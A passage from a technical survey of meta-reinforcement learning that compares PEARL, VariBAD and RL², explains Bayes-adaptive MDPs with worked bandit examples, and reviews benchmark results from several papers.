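$\bar V$ is a slowly changing copy of the value estimate, and the bar on $z$ means that no gradient passes through it. The encoder is trained to minimise this loss plus a penalty for differences between its distribution over $z$ and a standard Gaussian. The actor's gradient stops at $z$ and doesn't reach the encoder. PEARL therefore trains inference and the policy on separate signals, though the signal for inference still depends on reward. Rakelly and colleagues report that this worked better than training the encoder to maximise the actor's return or to reconstruct states and rewards.

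### What separation does for replayed data

PEARL trains its actor and critic with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that samples transitions at random from a replay buffer. Both networks treat $z$ as part of the state. A stored transition records the result of an action in a particular task, so it remains valid when the policy changes. To reuse it, the learner only needs a $z$ that the current encoder computes from the same task's data.

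An RL² agent cannot use single transitions in this way, because the learner has to replay whole sequences to recompute the hidden state. When Rakelly and colleagues replaced PEARL's encoder with a recurrent one but still trained the actor and critic on shuffled transitions, the agent performed about as well as the original but trained more slowly. When they also trained the actor and critic on whole trajectories, performance fell steeply, probably because consecutive steps are similar, which makes each batch less informative.

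Separating task inference from control makes replay easier and less computationally demanding, but off-policy training is possible without it. Rakelly and colleagues could not get an off-policy recurrent agent to work. Humplik and colleagues did, using what was essentially RL² with a different learning algorithm. On the semicircle task, their agent needed less data than an on-policy version.

PEARL trains its actor and critic on the whole buffer but draws the encoder's context only from recently collected transitions, which it refreshes every 1,000 training steps. Drawing the context from the whole buffer significantly hurt performance. This fits the gap that Humplik and colleagues measured. Old histories are valid evidence, but the encoder has to be accurate on histories from the latest policy because it will receive those at test time. With this arrangement, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times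 less training data on simulated locomotion than the on-policy methods it was compared with.

Posterior sampling restricts exploration, because all of the agent's systematic exploration comes from the randomness of $z$. When Rakelly and colleagues replaced the distribution over $z$ with a point estimate, the agent could not solve a navigation task in which only the area around the goal gives reward. And since $z$ stays fixed for an episode, the agent tests only one guess per episode. If there are ten equally likely goals, too far apart to check two in one episode, it needs 5.5 episodes on average to find the right one, even if it never repeats a guess. The agent also has no reason to make a detour to read a sign that points to the goal, because no policy for a known goal would do so. DREAM, which trains a separate policy for exploration, addresses this case.

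### VariBAD: predicting the rest of the trial

VariBAD needs no task descriptions, and its policy takes the whole distribution over tasks as input. Zintgraf and colleagues use a GRU as the encoder, much as in RL². After every step, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the task embedding $m$. A decoder network takes a sample of $m$ and predicts the states and rewards of the trial. If the decoder can predict where reward will appear, $m$ must contain information about the goal's location.

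The formal objective is the probability that the model assigns to the whole trial, $\log p_\theta(\tau_{:N})$, where $N$ is the last step and the actions are taken as given. Computing it would require adding up over all possible values of $m$, which is intractable. The standard solution is to introduce the encoder's distribution $q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})$, abbreviated to $q$, and to maximise a lower bound:

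$$\log p_\theta(\tau_{:N}) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau_{:N}, m)}{q(m)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:N} \mid m) + \log p(m) - \log q(m)\right].$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Grouping the last two terms gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\text{ELBO}_t = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\left[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:N} \mid m)\right]}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\left(q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, p(m)\right)}_{\text{regularisation}}.$$

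**Reconstruction.** This term splits into a sum over the steps of the trial:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau_{:N} \mid m) = \log p(s_0 \mid m) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\left[\log p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, m) + \log p(r_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, m)\right].$$

The encoder receives only the steps up to $t$, but the decoder has to predict every step in the trial, past and future. This is possible because training uses complete recorded trials. In the 2021 journal version, Zintgraf and colleagues tested other targets in a gridworld with a hidden goal. An agent that decoded only the past learned to predict no reward anywhere until it had found the goal. This was correct for the cells it had visited, and the loss did not penalize errors on the others. An agent that decoded only the future made sensible predictions for unvisited cells but sometimes predicted reward in cells it had already found empty, since it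 seldom returned to them. Decoding the past and the future together removed both errors.

VariBAD regularises its encoder with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. This term penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior $p(m)$ without a corresponding gain in prediction. The prior is a standard Gaussian at the first step and the encoder's own previous output, $q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})$, at each later step, so the penalty falls on changes of belief from one step to the next. This loosely resembles Bayesian filtering, in which the posterior from one step becomes the prior for the next, but a true filter would score only the newest step, whereas VariBAD scores the entire trial again. Strictly, the derivation also assumes a prior that does not depend on the data, and the encoder's previous output does.

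The justification is therefore mainly empirical. With a fixed prior, performance was much worse on a sparse navigation task, and in the gridworld the variance rose after the agent found the goal, when it should have fallen to zero. Without any KL term, the variance collapsed to zero and performance dropped slightly.

The full objective adds the bounds for all steps to the expected return $J$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(M)}\left[J(\psi,\phi) + \lambda \sum_{t} \text{ELBO}_t(\phi,\theta)\right].$$

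Training includes every $t$ because the agent needs a usable estimate after three steps as well as after three hundred. For long trials, training uses a random subset of steps to save computation. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder and runs only the encoder and the policy.

### Why the policy receives the whole distribution

VariBAD's policy receives the current state and the vectors of means and variances that describe the agent's estimate of the task. Suppose a corridor has an even chance of being a shortcut, and checking it takes ten extra steps. A policy that receives one sampled task acts as if the shortcut certainly exists in half of the cases and as if it certainly doesn't in the other half, so it can't weigh the chance of a shortcut against the extra steps. A policy that receives the distribution can learn how likely a shortcut must be to justify the detour. It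 can also change course during an episode, as soon as the estimate changes.

Uncertainty can appear in $m$ as well as in the variance vector. The decoder outputs probabilities, so a single value of $m$ can represent "the goal is in one of the 15 unexplored cells". A small variance therefore doesn't always mean that the agent has identified the task.

### Keeping the reward gradient out of the encoder

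The objective above allows the return to train the encoder too, because $J$ depends on $\phi$. Zintgraf and colleagues usually stop this gradient. The policy treats the means and variances as fixed inputs, and a separate optimiser trains the encoder and decoder on the ELBO alone. This avoids having to tune $\lambda$ and prevents the two gradients from interfering. It also saves time, because PPO makes several passes over each batch, and if each pass changed the encoder, the program would have to rerun the recurrent network over the whole history. Letting the gradient through made training about 66% slower, to roughly the speed of RL².

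The effect on performance is less clear. When Zintgraf and colleagues let the reward gradient reach the task-inference network, a simulated four-legged robot did marginally better at running in an unknown direction but could do much worse at reaching an unknown goal, depending on the relative weight of the two losses. Two environments are limited evidence, and the result supports blocking the gradient as a safe default more than as a general principle.

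Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, argue that policy gradients should not train the task embedding. They say these gradients would bias the embedding towards whatever helps the current policy, distort the learned distribution over tasks, and add the noise of reinforcement learning to the task estimate. They cite PEARL as a method that trains the embedding with policy gradients. But in the algorithm Rakelly and colleagues published for PEARL, the encoder's gradient comes from the critic, and the actor's gradient stops at the task embedding $z$. The argument partly applies to the critic too, since it learns the value of the current policy, but Rakelly and colleagues got their best results by training the encoder with the critic's gradient.

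### RL² as a special case

VariBAD turns into RL² if one takes parts away. Delete the decoder and set $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the expected return:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(M)}\left[J(\psi,\phi)\right].$$

Without a decoder, the encoder's only possible training signal is the reward gradient, so that gradient must be allowed to flow back into the encoder again. The result is a recurrent network trained only on the return, which is the RL² agent with a narrow layer added between the GRU and the policy. The numbers in that layer may still be called "mean" and "variance", but nothing is sampled from them, and the network can learn to store any information there that helps increase the return.

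Any advantage of VariBAD over a well-matched RL² agent must therefore come from the prediction loss, from the blocked gradient or from the narrow layer. The main differences between the designs are:

| | RL² | Belief network | PEARL | VariBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What trains inference | Return of the trial | Prediction of privileged information | Critic's loss and a KL penalty | Prediction of past and future states and rewards, and a KL penalty |
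| What the policy receives | Hidden state | State and the belief network's second-to-last layer | State and one sampled $z$ | State and the mean and variance of $m$ |
| What training must reveal | Nothing about the task | Task description, expert actions, task index or task embedding | Which task each stored transition came from | Nothing about the task |
| When the agent explores | At any step | At any step | Over whole episodes, one sampled task at a time | At any step |

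### The policy still chooses the evidence

Even with the gradient between the two modules stopped, the encoder still depends on the policy, whose actions determine which histories it trains on. If an untrained policy never enters the east corridor, the encoder gets no trials with a reward there, so it cannot learn to represent goals in the east, and its estimates cannot help the policy reach them. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because inference needs informative data and collecting that data requires a policy that can already use the estimate sensibly.

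A better signal for inference helps an agent learn from the evidence it has collected, but does little if it has collected none. All three 2019 designs ran into this problem. Zintgraf and colleagues trained VariBAD with 20 random seeds on a task where a robot arm has to pick up an object and place it near an unknown target. Six runs learned to solve the task and the other 14 learned nothing, which they attribute to too little exploration during meta-training. Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on navigation with sparse rewards, but gave it dense rewards during meta-training because learning from sparse ones was too difficult. In Numpad, Humplik and colleagues showed the agent random parts of the hidden sequence during training, even though their belief network was already trained to predict the full sequence.

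### The cost of predicting everything

One objection to VariBAD's training signal is that it rewards the encoder for capturing details that don't affect the return. Suppose the mazes also differ in the pattern of a flickering light that has no effect on the goal. The decoder predicts states better if $m$ describes the light, so the encoder spends part of its capacity on it. In the worst case, this could leave too little capacity to encode the goal, which appears in the data only as an occasional reward. An RL² network doesn't have to encode the light, because doing so wouldn't increase the return.

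The decoder already receives the current state and action, and its weights can store what the tasks have in common. The embedding therefore only has to supply information that differs between tasks but stays fixed within a trial, and the KL term penalises anything more. But the flickering pattern also differs between tasks, so the design only partly solves the problem.

Zintgraf and colleagues found that performance suffered when $m$ had only one or two dimensions but hardly changed with more. In the gridworld, five dimensions were enough, and performance was about the same with 1,000.

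A more direct remedy is to predict less. In all their locomotion experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues switched off state prediction and decoded only rewards. They did this even for a walking robot whose dynamics varied between tasks, because the agent performed better that way. This result partly supports the objection, since the state terms belong to the bound but the agents did better without them. Predicting only rewards filters out details that never affect reward, because they cannot improve the prediction. The critic's loss in PEARL is a stricter filter, keeping only what changes the expected return. A task description is also a filter, since it contains only what the experimenter chose to include. Each filter has its own risk. For example, an encoder that learns only about reward may miss a change in the dynamics that matters for control but has no clear effect on the rewards.

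These experiments used compact states such as positions and joint angles, which contain little irrelevant detail to waste capacity on. They provide little evidence about agents that learn from camera images, where the objection is strongest.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent variants keep the two modules but change the shape of the distribution over tasks, the encoder's input, or the experience used to train the encoder.

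A single Gaussian suits tasks that vary smoothly, such as running at different speeds. It suits a mixture of running, jumping and turning less well, because the space between two clusters corresponds to no task. *TIMRL* (Qi, Li and Huang, 2025) replaces PEARL's Gaussian with several, one for each class of task. A transformer classifies the recent transitions to select the Gaussian from which the agent draws $z$. Unlike PEARL, TIMRL needs task labels for training. The transformer's loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true class numbers, which is an odd choice because it penalizes mistaking class 1 for class 4 more than mistaking it for class 2. Qi and colleagues nevertheless report accurate classification and better sample efficiency on locomotion tasks that change over time.

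Soufi Enavati and colleagues removed actions from the encoder's input, so their model, CRAFT, infers the task from states and rewards alone. One transformer component processes the states, another processes the rewards, and attention combines the two into a Gaussian over the embedding. Without actions, the estimate depends less on a particular policy's behavior, and the encoder could also learn from demonstrations that lack recorded actions. On a benchmark of ten robot-arm training tasks, CRAFT adapted faster than the baselines.

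The method assumes that the sequence of states makes the actions nearly redundant. This is plausible for a robot arm whose controller reliably carries out each commanded movement. The assumption fails in Krazy World, a gridworld from Stadie and colleagues in which the effects of the controls can change between tasks. An encoder cannot learn what the controls do if it is given the agent's move to the left but not the control that caused it.

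Other researchers changed where the encoder's experience comes from. In a forerunner of this work, *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Ada and Ugur (2024) first train a gradient-based meta-learner, then reuse its stored transitions to train a model that infers a task's dynamics. In a new task, the agent collects one real episode, compared with 25 for an earlier method. The model generates more episodes from that episode, and the policy takes gradient steps on the generated ones. This hybrid falls outside the RL² family because it adapts its weights at test time, but its inference module is fully separate and can be added after the policy is trained.

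ReMAP, a system by Meng and colleagues, goes furthest in separating the two modules. It learns task inference on a much simpler body, such as a point mass, which can move without first learning to walk. The encoder reads the last 48 steps of states and rewards, again without actions, and the decoder predicts the next state, the reward and the task's category. The prior is a mixture that adds or merges components to fit the data, so the number of task types need not be fixed in advance. A high-level policy learns alongside the encoder, with its gradient stopped at the embedding, and issues commands such as a target speed. Each target body, for instance a four-legged robot, separately learns to follow such commands.

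After training, ReMAP freezes the encoder and the high-level policy and reuses them on every body. Meng and colleagues trained it for four bodies with 38 million interactions in total, compared with 160 million for an earlier method. The simplified body eases the chicken-and-egg problem because even a poor policy can explore widely with it. But the approach works only if the task means the same thing for every body, as reaching a position or holding a speed does. Meng and colleagues therefore exclude tasks that depend on the shape of a particular gripper.

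## What theory predicts, and small problems where the best strategy can be computed

In principle, RL² and VariBAD have the same target, the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the highest expected return over the task distribution. For a few small problems, researchers can compute this policy or a close approximation and measure how close a trained agent comes to it.

### Adding the belief to the state

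The best action depends on the agent's belief as well as its position, so the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (MDP) adds the belief to the state. Each of its states is a pair $(s, b)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $b$ gives the probability of each task. The agent knows both parts, so the usual theory of MDPs applies even though the task remains unknown. Zintgraf and colleagues call these pairs hyperstates and trace the idea to Martin in 1967 and Duff and Barto in 2002.

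As Beck and colleagues define it, the reward for an action is its average over the tasks that the agent still considers possible:

$$R^+(s,b,a) = \sum_M b(M)\,R_M(s,a).$$

The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with its average probability under $b$, and Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b'$. With $n$ steps left and no discounting, the most that the agent can expect to earn is

$$V_n(s,b) = \max_a \left( R^+(s,b,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{n-1}(s',b')\right] \right), \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

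A policy that takes the maximising action at every step is Bayes-optimal. In this equation, information matters only through $b'$, when a sharper belief lets the agent earn more reward later. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times at the start to test the grip, although this slows the first episode.

If there are few enough hyperstates, a program can solve the equation by working backwards from the last step. In a two-armed bandit whose arms give a reward of 0 or 1, the counts of wins and losses on each arm determine the belief. Over 100 pulls, there are about 4.6 million possible combinations of these counts, which a computer can handle. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, there are more than $10^{100}$ combinations.

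### An example with two arms

Suppose the agent has two pulls. Arm K always gives a reward of 0.6. Arm U gives 1 on every pull in half of the tasks and 0 on every pull in the other half, so one pull of U reveals the task.

On the last pull, an agent that knows U is good takes U and earns 1. An agent that knows U is bad takes K and earns 0.6. An agent that still doesn't know also takes K, because U pays only 0.5 on average. Working backwards, the two options for the first pull are therefore worth

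$$\text{K first: } 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, \qquad \text{U first: } 0.5 + \left(\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.6\right) = 1.3 .$$

Trying U costs 0.1 on the first pull and gains 0.2 on the second, so the Bayes-optimal policy tries it.

Posterior sampling does slightly worse. Half of the time, the agent samples a task in which U is good and pulls U, for an average total of 1.3. Otherwise it samples a task in which U is bad and pulls K for 0.6. That pull gives no information about U, so the agent samples again from the same odds, and the second pull adds 0.55 on average, for a total of 1.15. The overall average is 1.225. An agent that knew the task in advance would average 1.6, so even the best learner has an expected regret of 0.3.

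### Why training on return should lead to the Bayes-optimal policy

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that a network that fully optimises the RL² objective behaves Bayes-optimally on its training distribution, even though nobody computes a belief during training.

Their argument starts with a network that has to predict the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias. For each training sequence, a program draws a bias at random between 0 and 1, tosses the coin several times and scores the network's predictions by their log loss. Among the sequences that begin with two heads and a tail, the next toss is heads 60% of the time, so a prediction of 60% minimises the loss. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, $(n_H+1)/(n+2)$, where $n_H$ is the number of heads in $n$ tosses. Like the belief network of Humplik and colleagues, the network learns this from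 samples, without anyone applying the rule. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls this amortised Bayesian inference. Most of the computation happens during training, and afterwards the network only has to run its learned update.

Similar reasoning covers actions. Take any policy that chooses its actions from the history of the trial alone. Its expected reward at step $t$ is

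$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[r_t \mid M\right]\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_M b_t(M)\,R_M(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R^+(s_t,b_t,a_t)\right].$$

The left side averages over tasks first, while the right side averages over histories and then over the tasks that remain possible after each one. Summed over the trial, the left side is the RL² objective and the right side is the expected return in the Bayes-adaptive process, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other, with or without discounting. The equality depends on hiding the task from the policy. A network given the task's identity as input would learn the strategy of an informed agent, which never needs to explore.

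The strategy a network learns also depends on its training signal. Ortega and colleagues describe a second procedure, in which the network learns to predict the action of an expert who knows the task. In the two-arm example, the expert pulls U in half of the tasks and K in the other half, so the network minimises its loss by giving each arm a probability of one half. If it then samples its actions from those probabilities, it performs posterior sampling and earns 1.225. Training on reward leads to the better strategy, which earns 1.3, but Ortega and colleagues consider that strategy far harder to learn.

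### What the argument assumes

To represent the Bayes-optimal policy, the network's hidden state must distinguish any two histories that require different behaviour later. A two-armed bandit with 100 pulls has about $10^{60}$ possible histories but only 4.6 million combinations of counts of wins and losses on each arm, so learning to count is far easier than learning to treat every history separately. Where histories can't be merged like this, the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with the length of the trial.

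Training also has to find the best policy, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The two-arm example shows how training can fail. Early on, the agent hasn't learned to use what a pull of U reveals, so U gives it an average reward of only 0.5, against 0.6 for K, and the policy gradient pushes it away from U. If the agent stops pulling U altogether, it can no longer learn how to use the result.

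The third assumption is that test tasks come from the training distribution. Suppose the agent has ten pulls, and U is good in only 10% of training tasks. Never trying U earns 6.0. Trying it first earns 10 if U is good and 5.4 if it is bad, for an average of

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 5.4 = 5.86 .$$

A fully trained agent should therefore never pull U. If U is good in 90% of the tasks this agent later meets, it still gets a total reward of 6.0 per task, while trying U first would average $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 5.4 = 9.54$. More experience doesn't help, because K gives a reward of 0.6 in every task and the agent never sees evidence about U.

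In practice, agents often train on only a sample of the tasks in the distribution. An agent trained on 1,000 mazes is at best optimal for those mazes, and its performance on others depends on how well the network generalises.

"Optimal" also means only best on average. In the two-pull example, an agent that tries U first ends up with 0.6 in half of the tasks, although it could have had 1.2 for certain. Ortega and colleagues point out that agents trained to maximize expected return ignore this kind of risk. They suggest that changing the mix of training tasks in response to the agent's performance could make the agent more cautious.

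### When the best policy is not to learn

With ten pulls and a 10% chance that U is good, the Bayes-optimal policy doesn't adapt at all. More generally, if U is good with probability $p$ and the agent has $n$ pulls, trying U pays only if

$$p > \frac{0.6}{0.4n + 0.6}.$$

For ten pulls the threshold is 13%. With $p$ at 10%, trying U becomes worthwhile once the agent has 14 pulls.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied this trade-off in a bandit with one safe arm, which always pays 0, and one uncertain arm. The uncertain arm's mean payout $\mu$ varies between tasks, following a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Each pull then adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. A larger $\sigma_p$ makes it more likely that the uncertain arm is worth choosing, and a larger $\sigma_l$ means that the agent needs more pulls to find out. For a trial of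 $T$ pulls, Lange and Sprekeler calculate the best number of exploratory pulls as

$$n^* = \arg\max_n \left( -n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\mu \Pr(\hat\mu_n > 0 \mid \mu)\right] \right).$$

The first term is the expected loss from exploring, 1 per pull. The second is the return from the remaining pulls if the agent keeps pulling the uncertain arm only when its estimate $\hat\mu_n$ is positive.

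The size of the effect is easiest to see without noise, when a single pull reveals $\mu$. If $\sigma_p = 1$, the option of switching to the uncertain arm is worth about 0.083 per remaining pull, so exploring is worthwhile in trials of 14 pulls or more. If $\sigma_p = 0.5$, the option is worth only 0.0042 per pull, and the trial must have about 237 pulls before exploring is worthwhile. Noise raises these minimum trial lengths. Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions where the agent should explore and conditions where it should always take the safe arm. Longer trials widened the range of conditions where it should explore.

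The formula gives the best *fixed* amount of exploration. An agent that decides after each pull whether to continue exploring can do somewhat better, so the Bayes-optimal policy would explore in some cases where $n^*$ is zero. This makes the predicted boundary approximate but doesn't affect the main finding.

Lange and Sprekeler then trained RL² agents with LSTMs across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. To measure exploration, they tested the agents on bandits where the uncertain arm was always the worse one and counted how often they pulled it. As in the theory, some agents had learned to adapt to the task while others always took the safe arm, and the boundary between these behaviours shifted with the length of the trial as predicted.

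Near the boundary where exploring becomes worthwhile, chance determined whether a network learned to explore. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights under conditions where exploring was slightly better. Some networks explored and used what they found, while others never tried the uncertain arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. The two strategies earn almost the same reward on the training distribution near the boundary. But the two groups of networks would perform very differently if the uncertain arm became more attractive, and this would be hard to predict from their training scores.

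The pattern also appeared in a 6×6 gridworld with three goals. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of five places, and a large one in any of 11. After reaching a goal, the agent returned to the start and could go again. Agents trained on short trials walked straight to the small reward. With longer trials, agents learned to look for the medium reward and eventually for the large one. Agents that had found a better reward also switched back to the small one near the end of a trial, when too little time remained to reach the better one.

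When these strategies were tested on other trial lengths, the reward per step fell as the gap between the training and test lengths grew, whether the test trials were shorter or longer. Lange and Sprekeler see a practical problem for robots. A robot should adapt quickly, before it damages itself, which is a reason to train it on short trials. But short trials favour policies that explore too little to find the best behaviour, or that don't adapt at all.

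### Bandits with independent arms

Most of the direct evidence on how close RL² gets to the optimum comes from bandit problems. Duan and colleagues used arms that gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. They drew each arm's probability independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, varied the number of arms and pulls, and averaged the total reward over 1,000 test bandits.

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with several other methods. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that combines its estimated payout with the value of learning more about it, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest score. Thompson sampling is posterior sampling for bandits. UCB1 adds a bonus to arms that the agent has seldom pulled, and the greedy method always pulls the arm with the best average so far. They gave the Gittins index and Thompson sampling the true distribution of payout probabilities,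 and tuned every adjustable method separately for each setting.

| Pulls | Arms | Gittins index | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Greedy | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 78.3 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 74.8 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 78.0 | 84.9 |
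| 500 | 5 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 380.6 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 437.8 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 395.0 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 402.8 | 438.9 |

With 10 or 100 pulls, RL² matched or slightly beat the other methods in almost every setting. With 500 pulls it fell behind, most clearly with 50 arms, where it earned 438.9 against 463.7 for the Gittins index. Random pulls earned 249.6 there, so RL² achieved about 88% of the Gittins index's improvement over random pulls.

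RL² could outscore the Gittins index in some settings because the index was not the exact optimum there. Wang and colleagues describe the index as Bayes-optimal for a finite number of pulls, but Duan and colleagues state the classical result for an unlimited number of pulls with discounted rewards, and they also had to approximate the index. The index is a strong benchmark, but an agent that matches it may not be optimal.

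When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index at 50 arms and 500 pulls, it matched that method's performance, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning, not a lack of capacity. Unlike the expert in Ortega and colleagues' second procedure, the Gittins method isn't given the task's identity, so imitating it teaches the network a full exploration strategy.

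Duan and colleagues concluded that a better reinforcement learning algorithm could close the gap. The discount may also have contributed to the gap, because training gave late rewards little weight, while the scores counted all rewards equally. An agent that perfectly optimised the discounted objective would explore less than is best over 500 pulls. The imitation test can't separate poor optimisation from this mismatch between the training objective and the score.

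Wang and colleagues ran a smaller version, with two independent arms and 100 pulls. Their best-tuned agents had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but more than the Gittins index. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) used only 20 pulls in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* and found the trained agents' returns virtually indistinguishable from optimal ones.

More recently, the meta-trained agent in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* also earned more than Thompson sampling on three-armed bandits. Thompson sampling is a modest standard, however, because it isn't Bayes-optimal and often earned much less than the Gittins index in Duan and colleagues' results. In the newer paper's experiments, an agent trained to give no weight to later episodes still chose at random at first and became more consistent as evidence accumulated. Varied choices early in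 a trial are therefore not enough to show that an agent values information.

### Randomly generated decision processes

Bandits test exploration, but a pull never changes which options come next, so Duan and colleagues also generated random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. They drew the transition probabilities from a flat distribution and the average reward of each action from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Every episode had 10 steps and began in the same state, and a trial had 10 to 100 episodes.

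Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for problems of this size, so RL² was compared with other practical methods, including posterior sampling, an optimistic version of it, and BEB, which adds a bonus for states and actions that the agent has rarely visited. In trials of 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2 on average, and the best of the other methods, BEB, earned 150.2. In trials of 50 episodes, RL² was still narrowly ahead of optimistic posterior sampling, with 936.1 against 930.7. But in trials of 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7, less than both plain posterior sampling (1,939.5) and the optimistic version (1,973.9).

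Duan and colleagues explain the early advantage by the shortage of data. The transition probabilities alone amount to 450 unknown numbers per task, and 10 episodes supply only 100 steps. An agent can't estimate the whole task in that time, so it does better to settle early on a good strategy. RL² is trained with exactly the number of episodes it will get, so it can learn when to stop exploring. Duan and colleagues attribute its later decline to training, which becomes harder as trials get longer. The results on 500-pull bandits fit this explanation, because RL² also did worst in those longest trials, where careful exploration should help most.

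### Tasks with structure to exploit

With independent arms, a general-purpose bandit method is hard to outperform. Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with regularities, such as two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities add up to 1. A win on one arm then gives the same information as a loss on the other, so the agent learns equally fast whichever arm it pulls. It never has to choose between exploring and exploiting, and the Bayes-optimal policy is to pull the arm that currently looks better.

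Wang and colleagues used four versions of this task. The probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9 in the easy version, 0.25 and 0.75 in the medium one, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the hard one. In the fourth, the first arm's probability could take any value between 0 and 1. They trained agents on each version and on independent arms, and tested every agent on all five tasks. On the linked arms, agents trained on any linked version beat the agent trained on independent arms and did about as well as the Gittins index. The index treats the arms as independent, though, so matching it doesn't show that the agents were optimal.

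On independent arms the order was reversed, and all the agents trained on linked arms did worse than the one trained on independent arms. The theory predicts this, because a policy that relies on a link between the arms makes wrong inferences when there is none. But on the hard version, agents trained on the medium version did as well as or slightly better than agents trained on the hard version itself. Training on the hard version transferred relatively poorly to the others, perhaps because the weak signal made a good strategy hard to learn.

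In another experiment, the agent had to give up reward to get information. It had 11 arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed the target. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant that arm 2 was the target. On the first pull, the eleventh arm gives 0.55 on average and each of the others gives 1.4. But an agent that pulls the eleventh arm first can then pull the target four times, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that tries the other arms one by one until it finds the target averages 11.

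The trained agent learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then the target for the rest of the trial. Thompson sampling, even with the true prior, tried possible targets one by one. It never uses the eleventh arm because that arm is not the best choice in any task it could sample. The result shows that RL² can learn to give up immediate reward for information, with reward as its only training signal. However, this was a very easy problem of its kind, because the informative arm was always the same one, a single pull was enough, and the benefit came on the next step. Wang and colleagues also encoded each possible reward value as a separate category to make learning easier.

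Wang and colleagues also tested bandits whose payout probabilities changed during the trial, quickly in some trials and slowly in others. A good agent has to work out how fast things are changing, and discard old evidence sooner when the change is fast. The trained agent had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a simple learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. Thompson sampling here assumed a single rate of change for all trials, so a more flexible Bayesian method might have come closer to the agent's performance. To see how the agent adapted, they fitted the simple learning rule to its choices. The fit was better when the learning rate could differ between trials, and the fitted rate was higher when the probabilities changed quickly, so the agent had learned to adjust how fast it learned.

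The two-step task comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to distinguish planning from habit. The agent chooses between two actions. One leads to state A 75% of the time and to state B otherwise, and the other does the reverse. In each trial, one of the two states gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Suppose the agent chooses the action that usually leads to A but ends up in B and gets a reward. A habitual agent repeats the rewarded action, while a planning agent switches to the other action because it leads to B more often.

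Wang and colleagues' agent switched, although the algorithm that trained it, advantage actor-critic, does no planning. They caution that this pattern has other possible explanations. One follows from the task's design. The transition probabilities are the same in every trial, so training can build them into the weights, and the agent only has to remember which state is probably the good one. A single reward in B raises the probability that B is the good state from 50% to 90%. An agent that tracks this probability would switch at the right times without looking ahead.

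In the task with two unfamiliar images, one of which is rewarding throughout the trial, the best strategy is to guess once and then always choose the rewarding image. The successful agents chose correctly from the second choice onwards, with images they had never seen in training. Many training runs fell short despite using the same architecture as the successful ones. This suggests that the failures came from optimisation rather than limited capacity, as in Duan and colleagues' imitation test.

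### A gridworld with a known optimum

The clearest comparison between RL² and a decoupled variant on a problem with a known solution comes from Zintgraf and colleagues' gridworld. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 5×5 grid, and the goal is in an unknown cell, anywhere except right next to the start. The reward is 1 for each step spent on the goal and −0.1 for every other step, so the agent should find the goal quickly and stay there. An episode has 15 steps, and the agents trained on trials of four episodes.

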